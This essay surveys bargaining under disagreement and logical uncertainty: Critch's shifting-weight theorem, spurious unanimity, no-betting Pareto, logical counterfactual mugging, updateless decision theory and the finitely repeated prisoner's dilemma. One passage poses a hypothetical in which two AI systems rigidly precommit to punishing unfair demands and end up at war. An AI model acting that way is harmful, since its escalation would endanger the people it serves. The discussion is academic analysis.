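More influence does not guarantee a better payoff. Suppose Bob gives the signal a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. With equal starting weights, the machine still gives everything to whoever the signal favours, so Bob now expects 2.5, less than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation. He should ask for a higher starting weight. If his weight is 6/11, the machine is indifferent between favouring Alice and mutual cooperation when the signal appears. If it then tosses a fair coin, Alice expects 3.6 and Bob 3.25. The theorem describes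 the policies worth bargaining over, but does not determine which one the parties should choose. Critch notes that giving one party everything is also Pareto-optimal.

### Betting influence

The weights move as money would if the parties bet it on their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 units of influence and divide them in proportion to their credences. Alice puts 45 on the signal appearing and 5 against it, and Bob puts 10 on it and 40 against it. If the signal appears, Alice and Bob share all 100 units in proportion to what they bet on it. Alice placed 45 of the 55 winning units, so she receives about 82. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's money to bet, leads to the same payouts, so some decision theorists describe the parties as making Kelly bets with their influence.

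This seems an odd way for selfish parties to bet. The usual justification for the Kelly rule is that each doubling of a bettor's wealth is worth the same to them, but this is rarely true of influence. In the prisoner's dilemma above, raising Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.59 gains her nothing, while raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 gets her the better outcome. A selfish bettor would care only about crossing the threshold. One explanation is that the bets are altruistic, and the parties exchange influence to keep the policy Pareto-optimal.

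But self-interest may be enough. In Critch's example, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, and the robot then gives her the whole cake unless half a cake is worth more than 27. Since each party expects 27 from the bet, the robot stops betting when they would want it to. On this view, the weight Bob keeps after losing reflects how badly he was willing to fare in a case he thought unlikely, and isn't compensation for losing. This seems to better explain why a party would sign, because they accept or refuse the whole policy and need not find each exchange of influence attractive on its own.

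### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Economists usually treat unanimous support for a policy as a strong argument for it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that unanimity carries no weight when people's reasons contradict each other. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and he thinks an international organisation should not treat it as a case for funding the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the starker example of two sides who agree to go to war because both are confident.

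Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer must therefore rely on people's reasons for their preferences. When those reasons conflict, the observer would have to decide who is right, and unanimity does not help with that. Mongin concludes only that the agreement does not settle whether the observer should support the bridge, not that the observer should oppose it.

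Alice and Bob's policy fits that description. They both like it because Alice thinks the signal is likely and Bob thinks it is unlikely. Their payoffs add up to 5 whoever wins, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. An observer who cared equally about both would therefore prefer mutual cooperation, however likely the observer thought the signal was.

Mongin also discusses a theorem about observers with their own credences and payoffs. If people differ enough in both, such an observer can respect all their unanimous preferences only by adopting one person's credences or one person's payoffs, and cannot meet a stricter version of the requirement at all. Critch's machine avoids this result because the imaginary coin ties each party's beliefs to that party's payoffs. The machine does not apply a single credence of its own about the signal to both parties.

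Critch's theorem concerns what the parties would choose for themselves, so Mongin's objection does not refute it. Critch wanted to make sharing more attractive, because two nations that cannot agree on a policy for a jointly owned AI system may race to build separate ones. A deal that rests partly on mistaken hopes could still be better for both than a race. But the objection undermines the idea that the deal must be good because both parties want it.

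### A test for pure bets

Ruling out every deal between people who disagree would also rule out many useful ones. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a narrower test with two conditions. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief, even if nobody actually holds it, that would make them all prefer the change if they shared it.

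Gilboa and colleagues give two examples. In the first, Ann thinks the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. If they bet a dollar each on the price, both expect to profit, but the bet fails because no single probability would lead both to expect one. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it does not. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but will not risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 0.3, but he will provide the million for half the profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on any probability of success above 1/6, such as Agnes's.

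Gilboa and colleagues prove that no shared belief would make everyone in a pure bet favor it, if their initial holdings do not depend on the outcome and none of them enjoys risk for its own sake. The bet only moves money between them, so their expected gains under a shared belief cannot all be positive.

The table shows the test applied to Alice and Bob's policy and to the doctors' agreement. The shared belief, p, is the probability of the signal in the first two rows and of malaria in the third.

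| Change | Alice gains if | Bob gains if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mutual cooperation to the bet on the signal | p is above 0.6 | p is below 0.4 | Fails |
| From mutual defection to the bet on the signal | p is above 0.2 | p is below 0.8 | Passes |
| From both doctors defecting to both cooperating | p has any value | p has any value | Passes |

The test's result for the bet depends on what the parties would otherwise do. If they could have had mutual cooperation without the policy, the policy adds only a bet. If they would have defected, the policy combines a real gain with a bet, and the two pass the test together. To judge whether the bet itself is justified, an observer should therefore compare the policy with the best deal that does not depend on the signal.

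The doctors' agreement does not depend on who is right, so it would pass a stricter test that requires everyone to gain according to each person's actual beliefs. Because the doctors want the same thing, Critch's weights simply pool their beliefs, giving the two diseases even odds if the doctors start with equal weights.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the test can approve an investment that looks like a bet. Suppose Abigail and Bart have two units of income each and are considering a joint investment. It will pay her three and him nothing in one state of the world, and the reverse in another. She is certain of the first state and he is certain of the second, so this looks like a bet. Now suppose there is a third state, which both consider impossible, in which each would receive four. The investment now passes the test, because a shared belief could give that state a high probability.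 Requiring the shared belief to lie between the beliefs that people actually hold would exclude this case, but Gilboa and colleagues resist that because, if at least one person is wrong, everyone may be. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesians.

Gilboa and colleagues disagree with Mongin about how far the objection to spurious unanimity extends. They do not object when people trade because their tastes differ, since tastes cannot be mistaken. Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees about the facts. In a variant of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect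 it wants outweighs the other. Gilboa and colleagues' narrower position seems easier to defend, because neither group in this variant will find that it was wrong about what the bridge would do, whereas Alice or Bob will find that they lost something they expected to gain from the deal.

### What the agreement depends on

The parties must be unable to withdraw from the agreement. Once the signal has appeared, Bob gets 0 under the agreement but would get 1 if both parties defected. Critch and Russell accept that such a contract works only if the parties uphold it after its hidden bets are settled.

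Desai and colleagues used a simulation to examine the temptation to quit. A robot crosses a grid towards one of two goals. Alice wants it to reach the first goal and believes that every move will succeed. Bob wants it to reach the second and believes the ground is icy, so that one move in five will go astray. When every move did succeed, the robot first headed for Bob's goal. Each success multiplied the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1/0.8, and after eight of them the ratio had grown about sixfold and the robot turned towards her goal. Bob's expected reward then fell sharply. When the ground really was icy, the first move went astray. Alice had given this a probability of zero, so her weight fell to zero and could never recover, as would happen under such a contract to any party who was certain and wrong even once.

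The theorem also assumes that each party's beliefs are common knowledge, and that neither wants to revise its own after learning the other's. If Bob has evidence that Alice has not seen, she should want to learn it before she bets, and Critch suggests she might give up some influence in return. Critch also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs. Suppose again that Bob's real credence in the signal is 0.5 and the starting weights are equal. If he reports 0.7 instead, Alice's weight reaches only 0.56 when the signal appears, so the machine chooses mutual cooperation. It still favours him when the signal does not appear. His expected payoff rises from 2.5 under honest reporting to 4, and Alice's falls from 4.5 to 2.7.

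Finally, the machine must observe evidence about the dispute before it makes the decisions that matter. The doctors' specialist reveals the diagnosis only after they have chosen, so shifting weights could not help them, and the choice would depend entirely on their starting weights. Critch's theorem does not cover a dispute about a digit of pi, even though a calculation would settle it, because the theorem uses ordinary probabilities, under which neither party could be uncertain about the digit.

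## Deals made before a mathematical fact is known

Two people who have not computed a digit of pi can still make a deal that depends on it. They can treat the digit much like a coin that has yet to land, and agree on what each will do if it is odd or even. The difficulty is that once they calculate the digit, one of them learns that the deal requires a sacrifice, and that the case in which that person would have profited was never mathematically possible.

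### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes an extreme deal of this kind. Suppose Alice cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe, and Bob cares only about the number of staples. Omega, the trustworthy being from counterfactual mugging, has calculated the millionth digit of pi and created a universe that depends on the answer.

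| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Alice | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Bob | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The digit is odd. Alice is in control, checks Omega's calculation and gets the same answer. Bob then asks her to give him the universe. He argues that before she knew the digit, she would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other.

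Bob is right about what she would have wanted. If both of them honour the deal, Alice gets 10²⁰ paperclips if the digit is even and none if it is odd. Her credence that it is odd is 1/2, so she expects 5 × 10¹⁹. If each keeps whatever universe they receive, she expects only 5 × 10⁹. The deal is ten billion times better for her, and it is equally good for Bob.

While the digit is unknown, however, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can cooperate by adopting the policy of handing over control, or defect by adopting the policy of keeping it. Alice expects the following numbers of paperclips.

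| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| Alice defects | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |

These payoffs rank in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the standard game. Defecting gains Alice 5 × 10⁹ whatever Bob does, so a causal reasoner would defect. But that gain is tiny compared with what Bob's cooperation is worth to her. An evidential reasoner would therefore cooperate if her credence that Bob's choice will match hers were only slightly above 1/2, whereas in the standard game it would have to be more than 5/7.

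Once both players know that the digit is odd, the dilemma disappears. Alice can have 10¹⁰ paperclips by keeping the universe or none by giving it away, and Bob has nothing to offer her in return. She therefore keeps it, and Bob gets nothing. Both have worse prospects than before the calculation, when each could have expected 5 × 10¹⁹. If the digit had been even, their positions would have been reversed.

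Knowing the fact hurts Alice's prospects because it removes her reason to keep her side of the deal, and the same is true for Bob. The deal is a kind of mutual insurance, and nobody will insure a house after learning that it has burned down. The result looks paradoxical because free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who decides alone and can ignore it.

### Writing a successor

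*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), by the LessWrong user cousin_it, argues that an agent in Alice's position may have to honour the deal after all. It uses a version of counterfactual mugging with a "logical coin", in which a digit of pi replaces the coin toss and Omega asks for payment if the digit is even.

Suppose an AI program must write a successor to face this problem. The program cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the program will receive whatever the successor wins or loses. The program only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Writing one that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A program with a credence of 1/2 that the digit is odd values this bet at $4,950, so it will write a successor that pays, including when the successor has a proof that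 the digit is even.

Suppose the program faces the mugging itself after getting a faster computer. If it would refuse to pay, it would earlier have wanted to replace itself with a program that pays. An agent that never wants to replace itself in this way must act as its chosen successor would. By the same reasoning, Alice should give Bob the universe.

The argument shows what the ignorant program wants. Showing that the better-informed one should comply requires a further premise, that an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing. A reader of cousin_it's article asked whether anyone had proved that this is the best policy. Another replied that no policy can be best everywhere, because any way of deciding might be penalized in some world. The premise is more plausible if limited to worlds where agents' rewards depend only on what they would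 do, but even then an agent can question why its past ignorance should bind it.

Preserving ignorance is also risky in practice, because an agent that always acted as though the digit were 50-50 would accept foolish bets. Suppose someone offers Alice a bet that wins her $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses her $100 if it is even, and she has plenty of time to calculate the digit. Under her original credences, accepting without calculating has an expected value of $4,950, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd has an expected value of $5,000.

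*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), cousin_it's account of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for an agent to calculate the digit in the straight bet and still pay in the mugging. The agent chooses which program to run next, rather than an answer. In the straight bet, the best program calculates the digit and then decides. In the mugging, a program that calculates the digit and refuses to pay is worth nothing, while one that pays is worth $4,950.

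To compare programs, the agent needs to assign value to a case that may be mathematically impossible. The proposal, which cousin_it developed with Paul Christiano, gives weight to two theories. One adds to ordinary arithmetic the statement that the digit is even, and the other adds the statement that it is odd. One of these theories must be inconsistent, so it can prove anything. But the agent samples proofs at random, favouring short ones, and a proof that uses the contradiction may have to include a long calculation of the digit. Short proofs about what happens if the agent runs a given program can therefore still be informative. The proposal shows how such an agent might work given suitable starting weights, but doesn't specify where those weights should come from.

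### What coordinating agents may know

Vladimir Nesov introduced the logical version of the mugging in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. He originally wanted readers to give up the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not be different. But in 2012, he at first told Wei Dai that Alice should keep the universe.

Nesov based his argument on how an updateless agent coordinates with versions of herself in other situations. She works out the plan they would all choose using only what they all know, then uses her own information to find her part in it. If Omega had tossed a coin, the Alice who saw heads and the Alice who saw tails would have different information, so they would have to plan without knowing the result and give weight to both cases. But anyone with enough computing power gets the same digit of pi. Nesov argued that the agents can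 therefore use the digit in their plan, which need not sacrifice anything for a universe that could not exist.

On this view, only what the agents share now matters, so Alice can use knowledge that she would not have had when making a promise in the past. Learning how a coin landed tells her which of several possible situations she is in, whereas calculating a digit tells her that some apparent possibilities were never possible.

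Wei Dai replied by considering the moment before the calculation. Suppose Omega explained the setup then and let Alice replace herself with an agent that would later hand over the universe. Given her credences at that time, she would expect 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips if she accepted and 5 × 10⁹ if she refused. Wei Dai asked what decision theory could justify refusing.

Nesov admitted he was confused. It seemed wrong to him that learning a fact should make the larger prize unattainable, whatever the fact turned out to be. He suggested that the problem might involve four agents: the actual winner and loser, and a corresponding pair in the impossible case. All four could plan together if they ignored the digit and which of the four they were.

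He then changed his mind again, arguing that only the loser could receive the 10²⁰, which only the winner could provide. A winner who did not know she had won might cooperate in case she was the loser, but a winner who knew had no such reason. Informed players could therefore never obtain the larger prize, he concluded, so there was nothing to explain. Nesov later withdrew this argument as well, and Wei Dai said he was similarly confused.

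The disagreement is about whether the impossible pair can be parties to the deal. Wei Dai's question gives Alice a reason to include them before she calculates, but no obvious reason to keep including them afterwards. Nesov's original answer explains why she might stop, but if she did, she would regret not having replaced herself.

### If the digit had been different

*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) discusses a variant in which a payer like Alice always comes out ahead, instead of giving something up for a benefit that never arrives. Whichever way a coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one who considers only the actual result refuses and gets nothing. The article extends the idea to logical facts,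 where paying would again be better whatever the digit was.

But Omega then needs to predict what Alice would have done if the digit had been different. For a coin, Omega can in principle just simulate her seeing heads instead of tails. For a digit, simulating her calculation will always produce the real answer. Nesov's solution was for Omega to find the step in her program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replace its output with the opposite answer, and run everything else unchanged.

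Wei Dai asked how this would work if the disputed fact were that 0 is even. So much of Alice's reasoning depends on such a fact that there may be no single step to replace, and different alterations could lead to different choices. Another proposal is to compare the lengths of proofs. If there is a short proof that Alice pays given an even digit, and only a long proof that she refuses, Omega should predict that she pays. But this could penalise her because a proof of the digit's real value happened to be short. Nisan points out in *Counterfactuals thick and thin* that a causal model can settle what would have happened in the physical world, but we have nothing comparable for logical facts. Whether these counterfactuals depend on who evaluates them is a separate problem, which also affects agents who disagree about how their decisions are linked.

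Alice may have a reason to pay that does not require her to imagine different mathematics. If Omega uses Nesov's method and her calculation returns "even", she cannot tell whether the digit is even or she is an altered copy inside Omega's simulation. In the simulation, agreeing to pay earns the real Alice $10,000. She can be certain that pi has only one millionth digit and still be uncertain whether her calculation is reliable. This is a good reason to pay in the mugging, but it does not apply to the paperclip problem as described, because there Omega does not reward Alice on the basis of a simulation.

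### How much knowledge to set aside

If Alice should act as though she did not know the millionth digit of pi, it is unclear why she should not set aside other mathematical facts too. Wei Dai asked what deal she would have made if she had not known that the first digit was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent who set aside basic arithmetic could hardly reason about paperclips.

One answer is that Alice should treat as uncertain only what her programmer didn't know. If her programmer knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, she would treat only the millionth as uncertain. This fits the argument about writing a successor, because the programmer is the one who would have accepted the bet. But it makes Alice's obligations depend on her history, so two identical machines could have different obligations to Bob if one programmer had memorised more digits.

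Another answer is that a logical coin may need to be harder to work out than simple facts about how the agent behaves. Nobody would have made a deal that depended on whether 1 equals 1, because everyone would have known the answer before they finished negotiating. This gives a sensible result for very easy facts, but there is no obvious boundary between them and hard ones.

How Omega chose the digit may matter more. If it picked a position in pi by a random process that was equally likely to select an odd or an even digit, the selection was an ordinary coin toss, and the alternative was physically possible. Alice would then have the usual updateless reason to honour the deal, even if the process selected the first digit, which she has known since school. If Omega deliberately looked for an odd digit, she never had a fair chance, and a credence of 1/2 would have misled her about the deal.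 A fact like 1 + 1 = 2 can't be selected by a coin toss of this kind, because there is no collection of similar sums in which half come out differently.

A related suggestion, by cousin_it, was that about half of all logical coins land each way, so an agent who gives up the universe every time will do well over a range of such problems. Nesov thought this changed the question, because keeping the universe is best in each case taken separately, while giving it up is best over all the cases together. He thought cooperation was right only to the extent that the case could not be isolated from others like it. This seems reasonable, since an agent who expects to make many such deals has good reason to honour them, but that reason does not apply to a single fact that she knows Omega chose because it favoured her.

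A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposed a simpler boundary, in which an agent uses everything she learns by calculation but remains updateless about what she observes. She would pay if a coin toss went against her, but not if a calculated digit did. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and she could bind herself in advance to a deal about a digit if she foresaw it. However, she would miss some profitable deals that she had not foreseen. Soto doubted that calculation and observation are always easy to separate, and noted that other agents might still gain an advantage by refusing to act on what they calculate.

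### Learning and committing too early

Soto sees a fundamental trade-off here. If Alice lets her actions depend on a digit of pi, she can use it whenever the right answer matters, but she loses the benefits of coordinating with the version of herself who would have found the other answer. She faces the same choice for each fact she might learn. If she could foresee every use of a fact, she could decide in advance to use it when a quiz host asked for the digit and to disregard it when Omega did, but in practice she cannot list all the situations she will face.

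Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an earlier alternative to causal reasoning called timeless decision theory, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. She can learn the digit and then respond as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that she can learn it but said the trade-off is whether to let it affect her actions. She must decide this from an early prior, when she may know very little. She is then stuck with that judgement unless she uses later knowledge to decide which facts to act on, in which case her choice depends on that knowledge after all.

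This problem is worse when two agents try to influence each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other sees it in time. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done, and if both commit at once, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, and thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

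In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand. They define fairness slightly differently. Years later they meet, find each other's demands unfair, and go to war. More thought might have prevented this, but each feared that thinking longer would leave it open to bullying.

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would race. Suppose two players must divide $10, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless she gets $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, he can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Her expected share is then slightly below $5, so she gains nothing from the threat, however early she makes it. This works well against a player who is trying to exploit him, but less well against one who sincerely thinks $6 is fair, because about one deal in six then fails and both lose.

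Committing early is not always a simple mistake. *Taboo "equilibrium"*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to research on bargaining between AI systems, points out that an agent who waits to learn the other's demand gives up the chance to influence it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that we lack strong reasons to expect advanced AI systems to bargain similarly enough. Without some agreement about what is fair, even careful agents could make incompatible demands.

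### Open-minded updatelessness

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) challenges updateless decision theory (UDT) by repeating the mugging. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the last, so an updateless agent who can afford it pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

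Some readers were happy to keep paying. Another suggested that, for a digit, the natural time to stop was the day the agent would have worked it out anyway. That is one possible answer to how long past ignorance should count, but an agent who knew the rule might put off the calculation.

Demski's other example is meant to show that updateless agents can fail to learn even without Omega. Suppose Alice initially gives credence 1/2 to being on Earth and 1/2 to being in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on their latest information. She turns out to be on Earth, where someone offers her the ordinary counterfactual mugging. Paying is worth $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, refusing is better by her original prior, so she refuses even though she can see that there are no lizards. Even if her initial credence in Lizard World were only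 one in a thousand, a reward of $5 million would be enough to make her refuse.

One reader asked why this was a special problem for updateless agents, since an ordinary agent might also avoid apples all her life if she believed that a god would reward her for it after death. Demski replied that an ordinary agent can at least lower her credence in such a god as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving the lizards their original weight. Another reader suggested that the incentives might cancel out, since for every lizard that rewards a policy there could be another that punishes it. Demski accepted that the original claim was too strong, but thought exact cancellation unlikely. This seems right. An agent can dismiss one absurd world, but a prior broad enough to let her learn about unfamiliar situations will contain many of them.

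Demski considers a requirement called eventual learning. The agent remains updateless about recent information but gradually builds older information into her prior, so that she eventually takes every fact fully into account. She would pay Omega for a while and then stop, and would eventually disregard the lizards. But an agent who expected this change might want to prevent it, for the reason cousin_it gave. Demski offers the requirement mainly to show what updateless agents may lack, and does not insist that every rational agent satisfy it.

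Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise her starting prior when she becomes aware of a possibility she had not considered, or when she finds better principles for setting priors. Demski argues that people need this freedom because they do not know exactly which prior they would endorse. If an AI's designers had narrowed the right prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one could cause a catastrophe, they would want the AI to find out which was right rather than hedge between them forever.

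Under this approach, Alice could decide that Lizard World never deserved a credence of 1/2 and stop giving it any weight. She would have no similar reason to revise her original credence about the millionth digit of pi, which was sensible given what she knew. Soto objected that there is no general way to tell safe revisions from unsafe ones, because another agent could exploit a willingness to revise priors just as it could exploit any other kind of learning. Demski was willing to prove clean results by assuming that this problem does not arise, as long as the theory still behaved reasonably when the assumption failed.

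Demski also explores the idea that an agent's prior is a bargain between the possible worlds in it. Suppose Omega will come five times and Alice begins with $500. She maximises the product of her final wealth in the two cases, rather than her average wealth. This follows the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The example assumes they would get nothing without one.

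| Times she agrees to pay | Wealth if the toss favours her | Wealth if it does not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She should therefore pay twice. This matches the feeling that one can owe something, but not everything, to an alternative that did not happen. But the result depends heavily on the fallback of zero. If Alice in each case could instead insist on the $500 she already has, the unlucky Alice could only lose by paying, and the bargain would include no payments. Demski acknowledges that the unlucky Alice has no direct reason to bargain over a single mugging, and supposes that paying would be part of some larger agreement.

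### Setting an AI's goals now or later

Wei Dai gives the practical example of two people negotiating over an AI they are building together. They do not know how capable it will become or how efficiently it will pursue each person's goals. Much of this uncertainty is logical, since it concerns what their designs imply. They could agree now on fixed weights for their goals, or program both sets of goals separately and let the AI work out a bargain when it knows more.

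Alice and Bob might lose half of what they expect to gain if they wait until the facts are known. Suppose the AI can divide its resources between paperclips and staples. It will find that it can make 10²⁰ of one or 10¹⁰ of the other, and Alice and Bob consider each product equally likely to be the easier one. Without a deal, they will get nothing. If they fix equal weights for their goals now, the AI will make only the easier product, and each of them expects 5 × 10¹⁹ of what they want. If the AI applies the Nash solution after learning the facts, it will give half its resources to each goal, and each of them expects only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Fixing the weights in advance enforces the deal that Bob asked Alice to honour.

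But fixed weights can produce a bad outcome if the parties did not anticipate the facts. Suppose it turned out that the AI could make either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ − 1 staples. With equal weights, it would make only paperclips, leaving Bob with nothing in order to produce one extra item. A bargain made once the facts were known would split the resources evenly and barely reduce the total. Critch's shifting weights would not help, because they depend on how well each party predicted the AI's observations, and these two parties agree about the probabilities.

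Wei Dai also considers having the parties bargain as though they knew even less than they do. The AI could learn the facts and then carry out the deal the parties would have made without knowing them. In the paperclip example, this would recover the full 5 × 10¹⁹ for each. But Alice and Bob would have to specify which facts the AI should disregard, and they would again have to decide how far back to go.

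One reader suggested that the same problem arises for a person with conflicting values, who could merge them into a weighted average now or keep them separate until more is known. Another reader favoured keeping them separate as the safe default, because one should not discard information without understanding why it is irrelevant. This caution has a drawback for Alice and Bob, but they could partly avoid it by agreeing on terms for the uncertainties they can already describe, such as which goal will take fewer resources to pursue, and leaving the AI to bargain over anything they did not foresee.

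## Choosing a strategy from a probability distribution over opponents

Alice may have to play without knowing what kind of player Bob is. He might reason as she does, or he might always defect or always cooperate. The usual method comes from Harsanyi's theory of Bayesian games from the 1960s. Alice assigns a probability to each type of opponent she could face, then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected payoff of each of her strategies.

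### A single round

Suppose Alice meets a stranger from a population in which a share f decide as she does, a share d always defect and a share c always cooperate. An evidential reasoner would expect these payoffs.

| Opponent | Share | If she cooperates | If she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides as she does | f | 3 | 1 |
| Always defects | d | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | c | 3 | 5 |

Cooperating is worth 3f + 3c and defecting is worth f + d + 5c, so she cooperates when 2f exceeds d + 2c. If 50 percent of the population decides as she does (f), 30 percent always defects (d) and 20 percent always cooperates (c), she expects 2.1 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. Unconditional cooperators count twice as heavily against cooperation as defectors do, because defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. If there are no unconditional cooperators, she cooperates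 when more than a third of the population decides as she does. The earlier threshold of 5/7 was higher because any player who failed to match her was assumed to do the opposite of whatever she did.

A causal reasoner still defects, whatever the shares are. Her expected payoffs depend only on p, the probability that the stranger will cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) proves a similar result for players who care about each other to an unknown degree. All such a player needs to know about her opponent is the probability that he will cooperate. An evidential reasoner needs two such probabilities, one for if she cooperates (here f + c) and one for if she defects (here c).

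Caring about the other player can make even a causal reasoner cooperate. Suppose Alice counts each unit of Bob's payoff as a fraction α of a unit of her own, and thinks he will cooperate with probability p. With the standard payoffs, she cooperates when α exceeds (1 + p)/(4 − p). This threshold rises as she becomes more confident that he will cooperate, from 3/7 if she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect to 2/3 if she is sure he will cooperate.

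### Several rounds

Repetition gives a causal reasoner a selfish reason to cooperate, because her current move can affect her opponent's later moves. Suppose Alice has credence x that Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move, and credence 1 − x that he always defects. The table shows her total payoff from three plans over 11 rounds.

| Alice's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
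|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | 15 | 11 |
| Cooperate first, then copy Bob, but defect in the last round | 35 | 10 |
| Defect first, make peace if Bob cooperated, and defect in the last round | 34 | 11 |

Over 11 rounds, opening with cooperation instead of defecting throughout lowers her total payoff by 1 if Bob always defects and raises it by 20 if he plays tit-for-tat. Over N rounds, it has the higher expected payoff when 2(N − 1)x exceeds 1 − x, where x is her credence that Bob plays tit-for-tat. The credence must be above 1/21, or about 5 percent, for 11 rounds, and above about half a percent for 101 rounds.

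But the third plan does better still unless x is above one half. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round, so Alice can identify him without taking a risk. She then has to cooperate once while he retaliates, which leaves her only 1 worse off than if she had cooperated from the start.

This plan depends on Bob's willingness to forgive. Suppose the cooperative type on Alice's list instead defects forever once she defects. Defecting first then earns her at most 15, and whether she should open with cooperation depends on the 5 percent threshold. Her best first move can therefore differ between two lists that give the same probability to "a player who will cooperate if I do".

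### How a small doubt sustains cooperation

Bob may be an ordinary self-interested player who thinks about what Alice believes, rather than one of these fixed types. If it is common knowledge that both players are ordinary, reasoning backwards from the last round leads them to defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about whether both players are ordinary can undo this reasoning.

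In their model, Alice assigns a small probability δ to Bob being able to play only tit-for-tat, and the rest to him being an ordinary player. They prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in nearly every round. This holds in every sequential equilibrium, where each player's plan is a best response from every point in the game onwards, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

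The proof depends on what an ordinary Bob would lose by revealing his type. If he ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, his type becomes common knowledge, and both players defect from then on. His payoff in that round is at most 4 more than mutual defection would have given him, and in every later round he gets only the mutual defection payoff.

Imitating tit-for-tat is worth more if many rounds remain. Alice can cooperate until Bob first defects and then defect for good. Compared with mutual defection, she gains 2 in each remaining round if he is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if he is not. With n rounds left, she can therefore expect at least 2δn − 1 more than from mutual defection. A tit-for-tat player's total never differs from his opponent's by more than 5, so an ordinary Bob who imitates one gets nearly as much as she does. For large n, this is more than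 he could gain by betraying her once.

With the standard payoffs, an ordinary Bob is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. Both types act alike during this time, so Alice's credence stays at δ. She has little reason to defect, since he would retaliate.

When the doubt is small, the theorem guarantees cooperation only in long games. If we set aside equilibria that both players could improve on, nobody defects while more than 6/δ + 3 rounds remain. If δ is 10 percent, cooperation is certain until the last 63 rounds. If δ is 1 percent, it is certain only until the last 603, so the theorem guarantees no cooperation in a game of 100 rounds. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose. Even if Alice were certain that Bob played tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defections in the last nine rounds, although she would defect only in the last one.

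Cooperation can survive even if Alice knows that Bob is ordinary, as long as this is not common knowledge. Suppose Bob is not sure that she knows. He still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts deceived because she benefits too. The same happens if he knows that she knows, but she is not sure that he knows this.

### The choice of unlikely type

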